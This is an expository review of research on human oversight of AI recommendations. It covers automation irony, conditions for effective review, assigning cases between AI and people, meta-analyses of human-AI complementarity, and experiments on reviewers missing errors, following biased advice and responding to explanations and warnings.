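Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure this problem with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They combine it with correlation neglect, the habit of treating two sources as independent when both draw on the same evidence. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two flags raise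 it to 83.1% if the doctor and the system use separate evidence, but leave it at 6.5% if they read the same scan in the same way.

In the model, someone who double-counts in this way still gains from AI help when overlap is low. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, the person is better off ignoring the AI until it is good enough to decide alone. If the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, automating the decision eventually becomes the best option at every level of overlap.

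That last result depends on overlap staying roughly constant as AI improves. Amin and colleagues accept that overlap can change if the system gains new sources of data or people turn their attention elsewhere. A ministry could reduce overlap by having reviewers call the port's engineers instead of rereading the documents the system already used.

Showing reviewers the AI's answers may itself increase the overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that on questions the AI had got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when people saw the AI's three leading answers.

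### Time and the ironies of automation

Reviewers also need time to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed AI-written drafts with planted errors. The model caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The prompt counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking every line, which took nine lookups, saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective. People will have different catch rates, but they face the same trade-off. An official with thirty seconds per recommendation has no time for a lookup and can only approve or guess.

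More time will not help a reviewer who has lost the skill to use it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation causes that loss. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to supervise the machinery and take over when it failed.

Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then rely on the operator for the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. An operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. But physical skills deteriorate without practice, people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it, and an operator who has not been running the process has no up-to-date picture of its state. Someone who must step in suddenly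 has no time to build up that picture, whereas she noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to do so.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

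Bainbridge argued that an operator has "an impossible task" when monitoring a computer that makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough. The operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only ask whether the result seems acceptable, using the judgement that the computer replaced.

She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. She argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

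In the review model, these effects mean that *d* can fall as *p* rises. If years of approving good forecasts cut the imaginary reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 20%, the break-even point falls from 93% to 87%. A system that has improved from 85% to 90% would then be above the break-even point, so the reviewer would no longer add value, although they still would have at the old catch rate.

Bainbridge's paper is a short synthesis of other people's studies, and not all of it applies to government. The half-hour limit concerns watching a display, not reading a memo. Her argument about skill applies more directly, because a ministry that stops producing its own forecasts will gradually lose the people who know how to question a forecast. She reported a similar concern that the plant operators of her day would be replaced by people who had not learned the work by hand, as they had.

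### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system reliably:

- Knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. They call this epistemic access.
- Power to change the system or its effects, which they call causal power.
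- Self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive and to carry out a decision once made.
- Fitting intentions, meaning that the person actually wants to prevent the harm.

An official lacks knowledge if they cannot find out which sensors fed a forecast. An official whose rejection arrives after the fuel has left the depot has no power to change the outcome, so both *d* and *f* are zero. Sterz and colleagues illustrate the loss of attention with a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

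Motivation depends partly on incentives. If superiors punish delays but never question approvals, officials will want overwhelming evidence before they block anything. The work itself can also reduce motivation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback mattered. Interface changes made the work more stimulating but did not remove that uncertainty. The study is too small to show how common the problem is, and it did not test whether bored tutors missed more errors.

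Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three standards of success. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails. Error detection requires the person to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy also requires the person to leave good outputs alone, and the pair to outperform both the person and the AI. Someone who is well informed, alert and conscientious can still miss this last standard by overriding a very accurate system too often. Nor can a conscientious official make up for a ministry that allows only thirty seconds per case, and Gaube and colleagues treat time, resources and clear responsibilities as matters for the organisation.

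### Assigning cases to AI, people or both

An AI system is usually surer of some answers than others, so an organisation can automate the cases where the system is confident and send the rest to people, instead of having them review every recommendation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a method for deciding which cases to automate and test it on fact-checking.

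The method needs an AI system that gives calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true are true. If the AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true and decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees *x* gives the right answer. The organisation should send a case to a person when *V*(*x*) is higher than the AI's chance of being right, and automate it otherwise.

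Economists call *V* a sufficient statistic because measuring it lets them find the best arrangement without modelling people's biases or effort. The shape of *V* also shows how much of the AI's assessment people should see. If the curve is convex, bending upwards towards both ends, they should see all of it. This method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI conveys, not on the message's wording or the other information behind it. That assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence.

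In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material. They could search the web and saw an assessment from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI. When the AI's estimated probability that a statement was true was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by simply following the AI.

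Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements, then tested them on new participants that September.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
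| People decide every case and see its assessment | 73.5% (first-stage result) | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three broad ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without its assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were off by at most 1.6 percentage points, which supports the method well on this task. Nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the others added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points, compared with about 3.5 points when people had to decide every case.

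People followed the AI too little mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's rating was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated certainly true than on one rated 50–50.

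The August 2026 version of the paper replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and was 86.4% accurate on its own. The best arrangement now sends people 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5%, and its advantage over full automation shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Letting people decide every case with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%, and the simple model also predicts a drop. These are calculations from the 2024 participants' *V*, so they assume people would respond to the newer system's probabilities in the same way.

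### Decisions too rare to measure

Agarwal and colleagues had 45,030 first-stage judgements and the correct answers to check them against. A government deciding whether to open its fuel reserve has neither, which makes *d* and *f* almost impossible to estimate. Suppose a system is 95% accurate and a reviewer overrides 3% of its right answers. If a wrong override does as much harm as a missed error, review helps only if the reviewer catches more than 57% of the system's errors. After 400 decisions, which would take 400 years at one a year, the system would have made about 20 errors. If the reviewer had caught eight of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, so the government still would not know whether review helped.

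In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study decisions where AI forecasts are easy to get but hard to check. They ask when using the AI is guaranteed to improve on the person's judgement alone, even if the AI's accuracy is uncertain. A guarantee is possible if the decision-maker is confident that the AI meets some minimum accuracy and that its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If they do, the AI must be accurate enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to compensate. On real forecasting and social-science questions, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models did tend to err in the same direction. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

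The ministry can still measure reviewers on frequent questions, such as when tankers will arrive, and in exercises with planted errors. Bainbridge recommended simulators for practising rare events, but warned against deliberately causing failures in a live system, because operators would stop trusting it. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A good record in exercises is therefore mainly evidence that reviewers can catch the kinds of error the ministry's staff thought to plant.

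## Pooled experiments: do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A government that makes too few strategic decisions to measure its own reviewers can still look at experiments on how people and AI systems perform together. A meta-analysis pools such experiments by converting their results to a common scale and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, selected from 5,126 screened. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each comparing performance under one set of conditions. To be included, a paper had to give scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

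### Two benchmarks

Those three scores allow two tests. Augmentation means the human-AI pair does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, means the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

A human-AI pair can easily do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose a ministry's staff make 100 decisions about regional fuel depots and get 70 right on their own, while an AI system gets 85 right. When the staff review the system's answers, they correct 6 of its 15 errors but wrongly override 11 of its right answers. The pair therefore gets 80 right, which is 10 more than the staff alone and 5 fewer than the AI alone.

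Experiments score performance in different units, such as the share of images labelled correctly or the error in a predicted house price. Hedges' *g* puts them on one scale. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. It also corrects for small samples. A positive *g* here means the pair did better than the benchmark. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

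The pooled result was −0.23 against the better of the two (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and 0.64 against people alone (0.53 to 0.74). On the 10-point assumption, the average pair scored about 6 points above the person, which is augmentation, but about 2 points below the better party, so it did not show complementarity.

Results differed between experiments far more than chance differences in who took part would explain. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and AI together beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 comparisons, so the negative average has many exceptions. The average gain over people working alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparisons with the better of the two.

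The complementarity benchmark is hard to meet because researchers compare the combination with whichever of the two did better, which they pick after seeing the scores. A ministry would have to know beforehand whether its staff or its system makes better decisions, and for rare decisions it usually cannot know this.

### Which party is stronger

The clearest difference between experiments was whether the person or the AI did better alone.

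| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair against the better of the two (95% interval) | Pair against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |

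(When the person is stronger, both columns make the same comparison. The figures differ because the statistical model estimates all the groups together. Fitted separately, both are 0.39.)

People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is better than the AI at a task is also better at telling when to trust it. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) were the same across tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone.

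The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the number of errors it made cannot explain the difference. For every 100 bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. For every 100 hotel reviews, they wrongly overrode the AI about four more times than they corrected it. These results fit the explanation well, but they come from one experiment, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

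The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose among set options or gave a number, the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing text or code, the pair's average gain over the better of the two was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero, although it differed significantly from the result in decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation offers more room to split the work, because a person can supply the idea and the AI the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so one of the two answers was redundant.

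Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. In one, an AI system kept the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists gave feedback on the features an AI system used to assess patients, and the system then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries, which scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote unaided. Three experiments are too few to establish that dividing the work helps, though the first result agrees with the larger fact-checking trial by Agarwal and colleagues.

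In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called the overall loss the team's most surprising finding, but said that abandoning collaboration would be the wrong lesson. The article recommends that organisations run randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

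Participants who never find out which answers were right have little chance of learning when to trust an AI system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that this explains part of the poor result. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded, for each of the 370 effect sizes, whether participants had practice, how many cases they judged, and whether anyone told them the correct answer afterwards. Two coders coded each one independently.

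The typical participant attended one session and judged 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer, usually after every case. Three of those 10 examined how people's use of the AI changed as they gained experience.

Berger and colleagues then compared complementarity with and without feedback, using a Bayesian method that averages over many statistical models and allows for publication bias.

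| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all the studies, Berger and colleagues found only weak evidence that feedback mattered. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a model with an effect than one without, was 2.4. Where the AI also explained its answers, the factor was 21, which counts as strong evidence. Without explanations, they found no sign that feedback made a difference. They infer that an explanation is useful only if people can find out whether to believe it. Without feedback, an explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

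The reanalysis weakens the claim that people inevitably make an AI system's work worse, but it does not show that feedback enables the pair to beat the better of the two. Even with feedback and explanations, the interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The studies that combined feedback with explanations came from five papers, and one paper supplied three of their seven tasks. The original average is still an accurate summary of these pairs as researchers had tested them.

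If Berger and colleagues are right, their finding is discouraging for strategic decisions. Their participants learned the answer within seconds, but a minister who releases fuel may never learn what would have happened if it had been held. A system that explains its recommendation to a minister who cannot check that recommendation resembles the condition with the worst result in the table.

### Pooled results from 2026

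The 2024 data gave some reason to expect improvement. Average complementarity rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. Also, few of the experiments used generative AI, which can draft and revise in response to a person's comments.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) tested that expectation with a meta-analysis limited to generative AI, published on 26 October 2026. AI agents search for new papers, screen them, extract the data and update the results, following a plan the team registered in advance. The October run covered 420 peer-reviewed papers and 1,955 effect sizes, and had almost no overlap with the earlier set.

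The results were much the same as before. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The comparison with the better of the two uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not measure the AI alone. Those 54 may be unusual, and the others cannot show whether people added anything to the AI's work.

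Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both benchmarks, which further supports the pattern in the three earlier experiments. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect. Both findings are correlations, and the team tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The automated review could also have missed papers or misread designs. A recheck of the figures from 30 papers, using another company's AI model, found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the researchers' own checks were small.

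Medical reviews give a less certain picture. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies by June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy, and in the pooled estimate, clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one. The interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost uninformative. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

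AI assistance has a longer record in reading medical images. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies in which AI help raised clinicians' sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, from 66% to 79%. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 82% to 87%, though the overall improvement was not statistically significant. These figures compare clinicians with and without AI, but don't include AI alone. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports that unaided readers found 83% of fractures, readers with AI 88% and AI alone 89%, with nearly identical specificity. The one-point gap between AI alone and readers with AI means little, because only three studies tested readers with AI and the three figures come from different sets of studies.

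Combining separate judgements may work better than having a person review the AI's answer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of several people and several language models were the most accurate, and adding one AI model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses. With this approach, nobody has to decide when to trust the AI, but each case needs several qualified people.

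Some writers use the pooled evidence to argue for removing people from the loop. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, keeping humans in or on the loop to correct its errors will probably make results worse. The −0.54 in the 2024 analysis supports their argument for average accuracy. It is weaker evidence about rare, very damaging errors, which Vaccaro and colleagues accept as a possible reason to keep a person involved. It is also very limited evidence about humans on the loop, because by Berger and colleagues' count, only two of the 370 conditions let the AI's choice take effect unless a person vetoed it.

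### How far the results apply to strategy

The inclusion rules excluded most of what makes a decision strategic. Each experiment needed a numerical score, so someone had to define a good answer in advance. It also needed a task that the person and the AI could each attempt alone. Participants did not have to decide, for example, what a fuel reserve is for, and they would have earned no credit for improving the question. The pooled losses are therefore evidence against people as reviewers of answers, but the experiments did not measure the value of having people frame the problem.

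The experimental settings also differed greatly from a ministry. Berger and colleagues classified all 370 conditions as artificial, and participants in every one had only a single task. Pay depended on performance in 141 conditions and did not in 88, while the basis for pay was not reported in the other 141. Participants might lose a bonus, but they did not risk losing office or having to face people harmed by a wrong answer. Those risks could make a reviewer more careful, or more willing to approve whatever the system recommends because an override is harder to defend. The pooled data cannot show which effect is larger.

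Better AI should help people more and leave them less to add, so the age of the AI affects the two benchmarks differently. For 65 of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis, there was no working AI because researchers had simulated its answers. The 2026 analysis covers newer systems, but peer review takes time, so even its latest papers lag behind the models now in use. For parts of a strategic decision that resemble the experiments, such as forecasting when a port will reopen, a reviewer probably contributes less today than the pooled evidence suggests.

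A government that keeps the final choice with a minister, for reasons of legitimacy or accountability, has ruled out letting the AI decide alone. It needs to know whether the minister chooses better with AI help than without, and the pooled results on this are favourable, at least for short tasks. They do not cover how relying on the system for years affects the minister's staff. Vaccaro and colleagues note in the 2026 analysis that their estimates do not establish effects on learning or on whether people keep their skills. Bainbridge expected skills to decline with disuse.

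## Controlled experiments on reviewers: which AI errors they miss and what helps

The pooled averages show how well people and AI perform together, but not which AI errors reviewers miss. Researchers can find out by planting errors in the AI's recommendations on tasks with known answers, and randomly assigning people to different versions of the task. They can then estimate how many wrong recommendations reviewers correct and how many right ones they wrongly change.

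### Errors that take knowledge to spot

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures from companies' greenhouse-gas reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value supposedly extracted by an AI, and either accepted the value or marked it as wrong. The researchers had written the values by hand, imitating the kinds of mistakes that language models make on this task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

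Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The value in another table was correct, but to recognise this, participants had to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Most did not, and 79% rejected it. Missing knowledge therefore led people to reject a correct value as well as accept wrong ones. With so few tables, other examples would give different percentages, but the gap between the easy and hard errors is very large.

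Similarly, an official checking a fuel forecast will probably notice if it has last year's date, but may well miss that it counts fuel too contaminated to burn.

Large errors do not necessarily stand out either. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment from autumn 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers chose human estimates that almost matched the model's. The prospect of human oversight made the model more popular. Students preferred it 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and that figure rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

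The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust estimates with large errors, they tended to change them less. This happened whether the advice came from the model or from a person, and the likely reason is that a short profile gave students almost no way to recognise a bad estimate. A minister with a private message from an ambassador would be better able to recognise one, but an official who has read only the system's own summary would not.

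### Feeling in control and catching the defect

Reviewers often don't know that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six small tasks with an AI coding agent that edited the file itself. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two tasks had correct code, two had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. They told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

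Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not simply approved the code without looking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt at checking got.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
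| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check.)

The biggest drop is between running any check and running one that can expose the error. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, and neither did asking the agent in general terms to check its own work. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

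Participants spent nearly twice as long on the silent-defect tasks they got right as on those they got wrong (10.8 minutes against 5.8). They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, but mainly when compared with their own usual rating. A ministry will therefore learn very little from asking officials to certify that they are confident in a recommendation.

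### Errors that look plausible

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave reviewers all the information they needed to spot the error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw work with one right answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to either a colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought fair.

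| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague | Average distance, AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI rather than a colleague. The adjusted difference was 22% of the gap found when the mark was attributed to a colleague. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between these groups and other teachers could be due to chance.

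Most of the error was unrelated to AI. Teachers who believed they were checking a colleague's mark still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark, even though every answer had already been marked right or wrong for them. Accepting the proposed mark outright would have left them 3 points away. Some may have departed from those markings deliberately, since several told the researchers that they take illness or learning difficulties into account. But anchoring on a number someone else supplied seems to be a larger problem here than deference to machines.

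Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers leave a strict AI's mark alone because its strictness makes it seem competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the grader was harsh or lenient.

A biased recommendation can also look plausible. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay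 depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" model, which left out gender and nationality. The researchers, mostly from the European Commission, told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

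The professionals followed the two models equally often. On their own, they had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also shifted their choices against Italians, so the warning and the freedom to override did not keep the model's bias out of the decisions. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

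Some reviewers may apply advice selectively, accepting it when it confirms what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) as an example. One sample followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, but a later sample of civil servants did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, which may have made them more careful. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their own participants overrode the fair model to suit their preferences. Their data only partly support this, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no AI.

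### Rejecting good advice

The same professionals also ignored much of what the models got right. Even when a model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the group without AI, though most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

The same reluctance appeared in the fact-checking trial by Agarwal and colleagues. Two of the same economists, Agarwal and Moehring, worked with other colleagues to test professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but getting contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading, an error called correlation neglect.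 Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

These results are compatible with the evidence of automation bias, because one habit can produce both. A reviewer who gives the system moderate weight on every case, without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones, will accept some errors and reject some correct advice. Changing how much that reviewer trusts AI only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, so a useful remedy has to help people tell good answers from bad.

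### Explanations

In the Harvard Business School working paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment that tested whether reviewers are better at telling good AI recommendations from bad ones when the AI gives its reasons. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on which of 48 early-stage innovations to put forward. Some worked without AI, some saw only a recommendation to pass or reject, and others saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

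Evaluators followed the AI's recommendation more often when it came with a rationale, but they did not make better decisions than those who saw only the recommendation. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who saw rationales were responding to how persuasive the text was and how consistent it sounded across criteria. The rationales also appeared to lead evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential more often.

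Accounts of the experiment differ on whether explained recommendations were better than no AI. The 2025 abstract reported that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review that draws on the 2026 version, reports that only recommendations without rationales improved on human decisions. It suggests leaving rationales out of screening and calls for more research on how to explain recommendations while keeping people critical. In both accounts, the rationale increased compliance without improving decisions. The review also points out that people usually don't learn how a rejected idea would have done, which makes it hard to establish whether decisions in this field are better.

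Explanations seem more useful when they reveal a specific fact the reviewer can act on. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the most profit.

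But people do not always want explanations. When Chan made participants' bonuses depend on loan repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which he interprets as wilful ignorance. Participants avoided explanations less when he described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and improved their accuracy. If a ministry makes explanations optional, its officials may therefore leave them unread, especially when the answer could be awkward.

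*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more positive result for parole decisions, which became fairer when people were given explanations about the fairness of the AI's recommendations. The researchers simulated both the AI and its explanations to control the bias in each recommendation. They acknowledge that this limits how far the finding applies to real systems, which may be more or less persuasive.

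### Warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested a simpler remedy in three experiments, the first with 175 students and the others with 198 and 243 people recruited online. Participants played clinicians and judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 samples, a fictitious AI recommended an answer. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60–40 split. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

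The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants knew | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
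| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, but never had AI help | 4% | 6% |

(The wording in the first two rows is shortened. The figures for the second experiment average two groups of almost equal size.)

Warnings worked best in the second experiment, where they cut errors by nearly half. In the first, participants told that 20% of recommendations were wrong did significantly better than those told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. They did not do significantly better than those told that 80% were correct. The third experiment repeated the second's general warning, which made almost no difference while participants had the AI's help.

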